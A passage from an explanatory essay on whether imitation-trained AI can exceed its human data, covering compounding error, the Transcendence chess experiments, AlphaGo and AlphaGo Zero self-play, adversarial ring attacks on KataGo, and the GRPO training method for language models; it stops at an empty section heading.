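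For language models, the weakest condition in that explanation is that the learner can represent its demonstrators exactly, since no network is likely to do that for all the text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this condition fails. It proves that next-token training can then select a model much worse than the best one available, by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. Adjusting the loss helps only up to a point, because for any objective that adds up separate losses for each token, the worst-case factor is at least proportional to length. The demonstrations contain enough information to do better, but the known method for extracting it requires too much computation to be practical. The horizon penalty therefore returns for realistic models, in a milder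 form than the 2010 bound suggested.

Imitation errors can grow faster in robots than in language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem well behaved. With discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore proposes changing the data and the form of the actions, since changing the learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem.

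An informal version of the drift argument, usually credited to LeCun, holds that text generation must eventually go wrong because each sampled token takes a model slightly further from human writing. A commenter on the forum post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends it with the example of ChatGPT analysing a chess game. ChatGPT may write that someone has captured the queen when nobody has. Chess books don't contain errors of that kind, so the model carries on as if the statement were true, and its moves become more and more nonsensical.

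Another commenter replies that a writer can notice a wrong statement and fix it. Whether a model learns to do this presumably depends on its training data. The kart controller's data contained almost no recoveries, while the internet has many examples of people correcting themselves. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* similarly finds that plain behaviour cloning avoids compounding error if the expert's data are spread widely enough over possible situations.

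### The argument for a ceiling

Compounding error explains how an imitator can end up worse than its demonstrators. Even without any such error, there is an argument that it could never end up better:

1. Imitation training rewards resemblance to the recorded actions and nothing else.
2. The recorded actions include people's errors, so close resemblance means making those errors about as often as people do.
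3. A perfect imitator therefore performs as well as the people it learned from, and no better.

Toner's claim that next-token prediction tends towards human-level performance is a short form of this. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the argument into a theorem. Suppose $k$ experts each answer with distribution $f_i$, and each is equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator learns the average of the distributions, and its expected reward is

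$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

So the imitator can't beat the best expert, and in fact only equals the average one, which is a lower ceiling than people usually have in mind. But the theorem assumes that the model's answers follow the learned probabilities exactly, and that experts are no more likely to answer questions they know about. It also assumes that a given answer's quality depends only on the question, and that the experts and the model all see the same question. Objections to the ceiling argument work by dropping one of these assumptions.

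### Majority votes and specialists

Developers often adjust a model's learned probabilities before sampling from them, using a setting called temperature, $\tau$. In its usual form, it raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely option. If the learned distribution is an average over many people, picking its most likely answer amounts to taking a vote among them.

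A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. If five judges answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. Voting also doesn't help if the judges all make the same mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They took games from the website Lichess, kept only those between players rated at or below a chosen limit, and trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the games one character at a time. The networks received no board, rules or player ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

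At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives the first network's rating as about 1450. Both exceeded the maximum rating of the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

The improvement seems to come from avoiding blunders. For the network with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some. This is consistent with weak players making mostly reasonable moves but losing games through different blunders. A literal vote is impossible in most of these positions because nearly every game is unique after about 15 moves, so the network can only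 do something like voting if it treats similar positions alike.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied less in the stronger data sets. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player relative to a 2000 player, perhaps because players rated 1500 tend to make the same errors. This is plausible, but diversity and playing strength changed together across the three data sets, so the evidence can't separate their effects.

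Of the three achievements distinguished earlier, the experiment shows only that a model can beat the best contributor to its data. The contributors were deliberately chosen to be weak, and many people play better than 1500. The experiment also does not show that a model can produce anything novel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond the ability of a human expert.

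When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can work even if most people are wrong, unlike in the 40% example. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created artificial experts who wrote short paragraphs about a fictional world, and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on those paragraphs. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any one question, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong answers. Abreu and colleagues point out that real misconceptions are less scattered, since people who don't know a subject often get it wrong in the same way.

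Their second mechanism is specialisation, which doesn't depend on voting. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each scores 50% on a test covering both equally. Suppose also that each writes nine tenths of the available text on their own subject. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 will answer legal questions like the lawyer 90% of the time and like the cryptographer 10% of the time, so it will be right $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the time. The same is true for cryptography, so the imitator scores 82% on the whole test, compared with 50% for each expert.

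This works because people are more likely to write about what they know. Abreu and colleagues express the condition for two experts as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\right] > 0$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the experts' expected rewards on a question and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the probabilities that the text on it comes from each of them. In their simulations, models could answer accurately even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly stuck to their subjects.

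On legal questions alone, the imitator's 82% is still below the lawyer's 90%. Because the contributors specialise, a model can beat each of them on a broad test without beating any of them in their own specialty. A chatbot that knows more about law, chemistry and Dostoevsky combined than any one person has exceeded its sources in this sense, even if it is mediocre at chemistry.

Their third mechanism comes closest to producing something new. Suppose one expert knows where a person works and another knows which city the employer is in. Neither can name the city where the person works, but a model might if it has learned both facts and has learned from other examples how to combine such facts. Abreu and colleagues built test questions that no individual expert could answer and describe how a learner biased towards simple solutions would come to answer them. A correct answer would be one that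 nobody had recorded, so this meets the third sense of exceeding human data in a small way. It's hard to draw a line between combining known facts and discovering new ones, but combining two facts is still far from proving an open conjecture.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that imitating people can require abilities people don't have. He imagines a web page listing products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply, but a model reading left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows.

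The writer here has the privileged information that Kim described in connection with answer keys. To match the writer's output without that information, a model must be better than the writer at factoring. The perfect imitator of the first subsection would therefore factor large numbers, because the demonstrators wrote down the factors. In a less artificial example, scientists write the results section of a paper after doing the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the methods. Yudkowsky also notes that people may spend days on a text that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post, makes the same case against treating the smartest writers in the data as a ceiling.

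This refutes the ceiling argument as a claim about the objective, because the loss keeps falling as a model's predictions improve past human ability. But it doesn't follow that any model will become that good. Critics in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object that we can infer very little about what a particular network will learn from what its loss function would ideally reward. This objection is especially strong against the factoring example. As with the one-way function in the previous section, there may be no gradual path from guessing to succeeding, and a model that never learns to factor has only a slightly worse overall score. Predicting experimental results is a better example, since even slightly better predictions lower the loss.

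Yudkowsky also claimed that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". One critic called this a type error, arguing that human brains also predict their sensory input, a task that has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky answered that he only meant to reject the inference from "trained to imitate humans" to "no need for abilities humans lack". His critics mostly agree with him on that narrower point. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that "next-token predictor" describes the task a model was trained on but doesn't specify what the model has become.

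Imitation training therefore does not rule out beating the best contributor, or even producing results that nobody has recorded, such as the factors of a new number, but the objection is not evidence that either has happened. One reviewer of the post added that the question had become rather academic by 2024, because developers no longer train models on human text alone.

A model trained to imitate people might have abilities they lack and still not display them. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to foresee their mistakes, and who makes those mistakes when she plays that person. She isn't necessarily as error-prone as the person, but her performance would look the same either way. Getting such a model's best work therefore requires giving it a task other than imitating error-prone people.

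### Asking for a good outcome

One way to do that is to condition the model on success. Suppose the 100 Fibonacci programs are labelled, 95 as "passed" and five as "failed", and the model learns to predict each program from its label. If a developer then asks for a program labelled "passed", a perfect imitator will write the recursive version about 74% of the time, the loop about 26% of the time, and never the faulty program. It makes fewer errors than the programmers did as a group, even though it only imitates them.

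By Bayes' rule, the conditional distribution is

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

so each action gains or loses probability according to how often it led to a good outcome. This is only a partial improvement when outcomes are uncertain. Imagine a chess position in which players choose move A 80% of the time and win 40% of those games, and choose move B 20% of the time and win 80%. On average they win 48%. A model that conditions on winning plays B a third of the time, because B accounts for a third of the wins, and would win about 53%. Always playing B would win 80%. Lowering the temperature makes matters worse here, because A is still the more likely move even among the won games.

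A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a much more optimistic view from *Simulators*, an essay by a writer known as janus. According to janus, what a model can learn from a data set of attempts is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", not by the most capable attempt, although that structure may not be easy to extract. In chess, for example, a model might combine one player's openings with another's endgames and so play better than either, much as in the example of the lawyer and the cryptographer.

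Conditioning by itself shows only that an imitator can beat the average contributor when the data are labeled to show which attempts went well. For the Fibonacci programs, those labels come from a verifier, so the model is no longer learning from resemblance alone, and the first premise of the ceiling argument doesn't strictly apply.

A developer also can't get arbitrarily high performance just by asking for it. If no game in the data involves a player rated above 2800, a request for moves by a player rated 3500 has no defined answer, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero. The model will still produce moves, perhaps by extending the difference between weak and strong players, but the data don't determine whether those moves are good. Similarly, a promising move that no recorded player has tried has no win rate to condition on, so a model that only has the recordings must guess from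 similar positions.

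## How AlphaGo learned from its own games

A Go program can test an untried move by playing the game to the end and counting the score. DeepMind's AlphaGo of 2016 first learned to copy human players, then learned from its own games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random moves and used no human games.

### The 2016 system

AlphaGo's training began with imitation of human moves, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A policy network learned from about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on the online server KGS. On positions held back from training, the network picked the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from another group. DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy that matched the human move only 24% of the time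 but chose a move in two microseconds, compared with three milliseconds for the large network.

Next came reinforcement learning. DeepMind copied the policy network and let the copy play against earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from a growing pool so that it would not learn to beat only its latest self. With $z = +1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, each move $a$ that the network had made in a position $s$ then moved the weights $\rho$ in the direction

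$$z \, \nabla_\rho \log p_\rho(a \mid s)$$

This is the update from the Fibonacci example, except that failures now count as $-1$, so moves from lost games become less likely. The signal is crude because every move in a won game becomes more likely, including blunders that the opponent failed to punish. Only averaging over many games separates the good moves from the bad. After one day and about 1.3 million games, the new policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one.

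The self-play policy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, without looking ahead, while Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move. The paper compares this with a win rate of 11% for supervised learning. That figure belongs to an older network, which Maddison, Huang and colleagues presented in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), and not to AlphaGo's own policy before self-play. The rise from 11% to 85% therefore includes the effect of any other improvements DeepMind had made to the network since then. The 80% win rate against AlphaGo's own policy before self-play is a cleaner measure of what self-play added, because those two policies had the same structure and starting weights.

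The older network is also a real example of asking an imitator for a good outcome, because its input included the rank of the player it was to imitate. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of its games when Maddison and colleagues set this rank to 1 dan and 68% when they set it to 9 dan. Nine dan was the highest rank in the data, so they could not ask for a stronger player.

AlphaGo's third component was a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first tried to train it on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and used a single position from each, after which the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.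 Taking one position from each human game would have yielded only 160,000 positions, too few to train the network.

### How the search works

Go offers about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. Monte Carlo tree search examines a small and growing part of the tree. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, it stores a prior probability $P(s,a)$ from the policy network, the number of visits $N(s,a)$ so far, and the average evaluation $Q(s,a)$ of the positions it has reached through that move. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

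$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has not yet visited much. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and adds the result to the averages of all the moves on the path there. In the 2016 version, that evaluation was the mean of two numbers: the value network's estimate, and the result of a quick game that the cruder policy played out to the end. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

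Search made AlphaGo much stronger. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. In DeepMind's tournament, the policy network alone had a rating of 1,517, and the complete program had 2,890. A larger version, running on many machines, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

The priors in this search came from the human-trained policy because the complete program played better with them, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues write that this was "presumably" because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Variety could matter because the bonus in the search formula is proportional to the prior. A good move with a prior of 0.001 receives 1/300 of the bonus it would with a prior of 0.3, so the search may never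 examine it. The stronger player was therefore not the better source of moves to examine, though self-play still contributed the better value network.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, with parameters $\theta$, that takes a position $s$ and returns both move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$ between $-1$ and $1$. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, start it with random weights and repeat one cycle. From every position in a game, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, using $v$ alone to evaluate new positions. It turns the visit counts into probabilities

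$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, and draws its move from them. When the game ends, the program scores it and labels each position with $z$, which is $+1$ if the player to move there went on to win and $-1$ otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to lower the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

and the updated network guides the search in the next games. The first term moves the value towards the actual result, and the second moves the policy towards the search's probabilities. The last term keeps the weights small, which helps to prevent memorisation.

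Take a position with three plausible moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Early in the search, the bonus dominates and the visits roughly follow the priors. Suppose A then turns out to allow a strong reply, while the positions after B look better. More and more simulations go through B, and the final counts are 200, 1,300 and 100. At a temperature of 1, dividing by 1,600 gives the search targets:

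| Move | Prior | Visits | Search target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 200 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,300 | 0.8125 |
| C | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0625 |

A small difference in quality is enough to produce this reversal. If $k = 1$, the bonus at the end is about 0.119 for A and 0.009 for B. The search keeps the sum of evaluation and bonus roughly equal across the moves, so B's average evaluation needs to be only about 0.11 higher than A's. Evaluations run from $-1$ to $1$, so this is a difference of five or six percentage points in the chance of winning.

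With natural logarithms, the policy term for this position is 1.19 before training. Its minimum is 0.60, the entropy of the targets, which it would reach if the network matched them exactly. For the value term, suppose the network estimated $v = 0.2$, a 60% chance of winning, and the player then lost. The squared error is $(-1 - 0.2)^2 = 1.44$, and training lowers the estimate. The original estimate may have been reasonable if the decisive mistake came fifty moves later, but over many games such errors average out.

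If the network learns the targets well, the next search from this position will start with B at about 0.8. Most simulations will then explore B's continuations from the beginning, so the search will examine them more deeply than before. It may confirm B or find a flaw that the previous search missed.

The program needs some variety in its games, or it would keep playing the moves it already rates highly. For the first 30 moves of each game, it uses a temperature of 1, which means it picks each move with probability proportional to how often its search visited that move. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the prior move probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that any legal move has some chance of a visit. A new network must beat the current best one in more than 55% of 400 test games before it can generate games. A network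 of equal strength would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time.

### Why the network can learn from its own search

The loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network that guides it would pick alone. Researchers call such a procedure policy improvement. The network evaluates a position without looking ahead, while the search uses the rules to work out exactly which positions can follow, applies the same network to hundreds of them, and averages the results. Later positions tend to be easier to evaluate because less of the game remains, and where the search reaches the end of the game, it uses the score instead of the network's estimate.

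Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger, even after its longest training run. The program rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the program with search, although nobody can measure such odds directly. Having learned from millions of searches, the network alone was still almost as strong as the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which rated 3,144 on the same scale with search running on 176 graphics processors.

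The policy term in the loss, $-\pi^\top \log p$, is the imitation loss with the search's probabilities in place of a person's move. AlphaGo Zero is therefore also an imitator, but it copies its own search. The argument for a ceiling was that an imitator ends up no better than its demonstrators. Here the demonstrator is the search, which improves whenever the network does, so it doesn't set a fixed limit. The procedure also resembles DAgger, with the search in place of the expert.

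Search also provides much more detailed feedback than the final result. In his interview with Jang, Dwarkesh says that plain reinforcement learning for a language model has to determine which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer, while tree search suggests "a strictly better action every single move". "Strictly" is too strong, since Silver and colleagues claim only that search usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone. If the network misjudges all the positions that follow a move in the same way, averaging its evaluations doesn't remove the error. Tree search also has not transferred readily to language models, partly because text offers far more possible continuations than a Go board.

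Without the game result $z$, the network and the search could converge on evaluations that have nothing to do with winning. The result also allows learning to start from random weights, when the search has nothing useful to average. Even random games have a winner, and positions near the end of a game are the easiest to connect with the result. Presumably the value estimates become reliable there first, and search then uses them to improve the estimates for earlier positions.

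### Self-taught and human-trained players

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. At the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, playing on one machine with four of Google's AI chips while its opponent used 48. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

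In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Its win over Master shows that a program can reach this level without starting from human games, but not that human games held Master back. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but began with human games. It also had hand-designed inputs and still played out quick games to evaluate positions, and these differences may have contributed to its loss.

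A more controlled experiment compares AlphaGo Zero's three-day network with one of identical architecture that learned from human games on KGS. The human-trained network was better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. At the end, the human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves more accurately, at 54.3% against 49.0%, even though it was the weaker player. According to the paper's text, it was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but the paper's table gives it the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177. If the table is right, the self-taught network was better at predicting the winners of human games too.

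The comparison uses the same architecture for both networks, but the amount and quality of their data differ. The KGS games came from amateurs, and generating millions of self-play games with search took far more computing power than reading an archive. A network trained on an equally large collection of professional games might have done better, but no such collection exists, while a self-play program can always generate more games.

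AlphaGo Zero exceeded human data in two of the three senses that people give the phrase. First, its record against AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master implies that it was stronger than the best human players, although Silver and colleagues tested it only against other programs. Facebook (2018) provided more direct evidence with ELF OpenGo, an open-source reproduction of the method that won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Second, AlphaGo Zero found new corner sequences. It rediscovered several standard ones that professionals play, used them for a while, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It also learned some parts of the game in a different order from humans. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

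### What Go supplies

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it relied heavily on the properties of Go. The rules are exact, so a program can compute the position after any move and return to an earlier position any number of times. The three-day run needed more than a trillion simulations, at 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move.

Go also has a complete verifier, Tromp-Taylor scoring, which AlphaGo Zero used during training. The second player receives compensation that includes half a point, so no game ends in a draw. Even a game between two random players therefore has a winner, whereas a language model with random weights would almost never write a working program.

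A win for one player is also a loss for the other, so whenever one improves, the other faces a harder task. Nobody has to write these harder tasks, whereas language models need a supply of new ones, which some researchers now use a model to write. Because the opponent is a copy, the players are equally strong and each wins about half the time, which is when a result carries the most information. Wang and colleagues had to match the players' strength by hand when they trained an opponent against KataGo. A network with random weights would have lost almost every game, so they started with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the opponent's win rate rose.

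DeepMind's later programs show which of these properties the method can do without. AlphaZero (2017) learned Go, chess and shogi in nearly the same way and beat the leading programs in each. MuZero (2019) matched it without using the rules inside its search, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves and planned with those predictions. Its training games still followed the real rules and ended in real results. A program can therefore learn a substitute for an exact simulator, provided it can still practise in the real game and find out who won.

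The method has also become much cheaper. Jang told Dwarkesh that David Wu's KataGo cut the computing power needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. He said that with help from AI coding tools, people can now do with a few thousand dollars of rented computing power what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

### StarCraft II and Diplomacy

StarCraft II, a computer war game, has two players and a clear winner, but it is much less suited to self-play. Players act in real time, see only part of the map and choose from an enormous number of possible commands. Two players who issue random commands will hardly ever build an army, so a program can learn little from their games about how to win. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar (2019) to imitate recorded human games, and in later training penalised it for straying too far from human play.

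Strategies in StarCraft can also beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so a player who learns to defeat its latest self may forget how to defeat an older one. To prevent this, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of many agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar reached the game's grandmaster rank and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, short of the clear superiority over everyone that AlphaGo Zero's results imply.

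Complicated games don't always require human examples. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team game of similar complexity, after learning through self-play without recordings of human games. But its developers helped it by rewarding intermediate successes, such as collecting gold, and by restricting some of the game's options. A random player can collect some gold by chance long before it can win a match, so these rewards partly replaced the human games that AlphaStar learned from.

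Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe, is difficult because its seven players compete but can't get far without cooperating. A two-player game with opposed interests has an ideal strategy that does not lose on average to anyone, so a player can in principle find it without playing against humans. With seven players there is no such guarantee, because a good strategy depends on what the others expect. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does it. Agents that play only against copies of themselves may settle on either convention, and will then do badly among people who chose the other.

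In 2021, researchers at Meta trained an agent without human data that became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game without negotiation, they found evidence that the agent played in a way that was incompatible with agents that had learned from human games. In 2022, the group combined self-play with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. Two agents trained this way played in a 200-game tournament with people, and both scored higher on average than every human participant who played more than two games.

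AlphaStar needed human data to reach competent play in StarCraft, while the Diplomacy agents needed it to learn about the people they would be playing with. More self-play could not have taught them this because, although the verifier scored every game correctly, the agents were playing against themselves rather than people.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In two-player zero-sum games such as Go, idealised forms of self-play converge on an unbeatable strategy. Practical training only approximates them and can leave serious weaknesses. Wang and colleagues exposed such weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, by training two opponents against it. The second opponent is more revealing because its wins did not depend on a scoring convention.

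This opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, more than enough for superhuman play, and still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million. Looking further ahead gives only limited protection because the same network evaluates the positions the search reaches. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

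A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then used its method without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. KataGo remains far stronger than any human in ordinary games, but it failed at a judgement that amateurs make easily.

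In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different version of the attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more of this training would help. A newly trained attacker won 65% of games against the KataGo network of December 2023, which had received over twice as much of the training, at 4,096 simulations. The developers added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations. A third opponent exploited an unrelated weakness, leading KataGo to give away two stones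 that it could not win back because a rule it had trained under forbids repeating an earlier position.

Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. Given a moderate amount of search, each defender learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just faced. Yet the final attacker won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker, which had never played any of the intermediate defenders, won 81% at 512 simulations after training with less than 5% as much compute as the defender. The successful attacks differed in the size and shape of the ring and the stones inside it, which would hardly matter to a person. The defenders seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

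The type of network was another possible cause of the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches and so might fail to detect that a long chain of stones closes into a loop. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level player using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat it too.

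Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same way of reasoning may explore too little, and can settle on a method of judging groups that fails badly for rings. This is an argument by elimination, and ruling out one type of network leaves other possible causes, such as the way the search produces training targets. But the explanation is plausible, because if both players judge a ring to be safe, neither will try to capture it, so the mistake loses no games and training doesn't correct it. The evenly matched opponent that makes self-play efficient would then also allow such errors to persist. They suggest that training against a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league, might make programs more robust but would require more computation. The nine rounds of attack and defence were a modest step in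 that direction, and they made KataGo harder to exploit but not secure.

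## How language models are trained on verifiable rewards

A Go program in self-play wins about half its games against a copy of itself, so a win is better than average and a loss is worse. A language model solving a mathematics problem has no opponent, and one correct answer could mean that the model is skilled or that the problem is easy. A developer can tell which by having the model attempt the same problem several times. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed and used for DeepSeek-R1, compares these repeated attempts during training.

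### One training step

The model first samples a group of $G$ answers to one question, and a verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

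Take the eight Fibonacci programs again, of which two passed the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing program gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each failing one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. The first update moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

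which is the plain update from before with advantages in place of rewards. The two good programs still become more likely, and the six bad ones now become less likely.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so anything that all attempts share cancels out. All eight programs open with `def fib(n):`, and the total weight on those tokens is $2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, which is zero apart from rounding. Under the plain update, the two successes would have made that line more likely, even though it didn't affect which programs passed.

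Training does change the probabilities of the tokens where the programs diverge. Suppose three recursive programs continue with `if` and five loops continue with `a`, and each set contains one success. The total weight is $1.73 - 2 \times 0.58 \approx +0.58$ on `if` and $1.73 - 4 \times 0.58 \approx -0.58$ on `a`. The model becomes less likely to start a loop, even though one of the loops was correct, because a third of the recursive programs passed and only a fifth of the loops did. With eight attempts, a difference like this is mostly luck, and it takes many groups to average it out.

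Dividing by the standard deviation gives unusual results more weight. If one program in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. If seven pass, each gets 0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65.

Sampling answers is expensive, so developers often make several updates from the same batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO tracks the change with the ratio $w_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the batch, and raises the objective

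$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(w_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. If $\epsilon = 0.2$, a passing program stops contributing once the model is 20% more likely to write it than when it was sampled, and a failing one stops once it is 20% less likely. This prevents the model from changing drastically based on eight attempts. The limit is tight when applied to whole answers, because a 35-token program becomes 20% more likely when each of its tokens becomes about 0.5% more likely. Many implementations apply the limit to each token separately instead.

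The last term penalizes moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength $\beta$. A model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, so DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. PPO uses those predictions to estimate each token's advantage. Guo and colleagues argue that the final reward is especially hard to predict when the reasoning is long, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

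Their comparison on mathematics problems supports this. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the setting $\lambda$ at its usual value of 0.95, but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$. A lower $\lambda$ makes PPO rely more on the second network's predictions and less on the actual result. At 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has 0.6% of its full weight ($0.95^{100}$), so training on the early part of a long answer depends almost entirely on those predictions. The improvement at $\lambda = 1$ suggests that they were poor.

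### Groups without a signal

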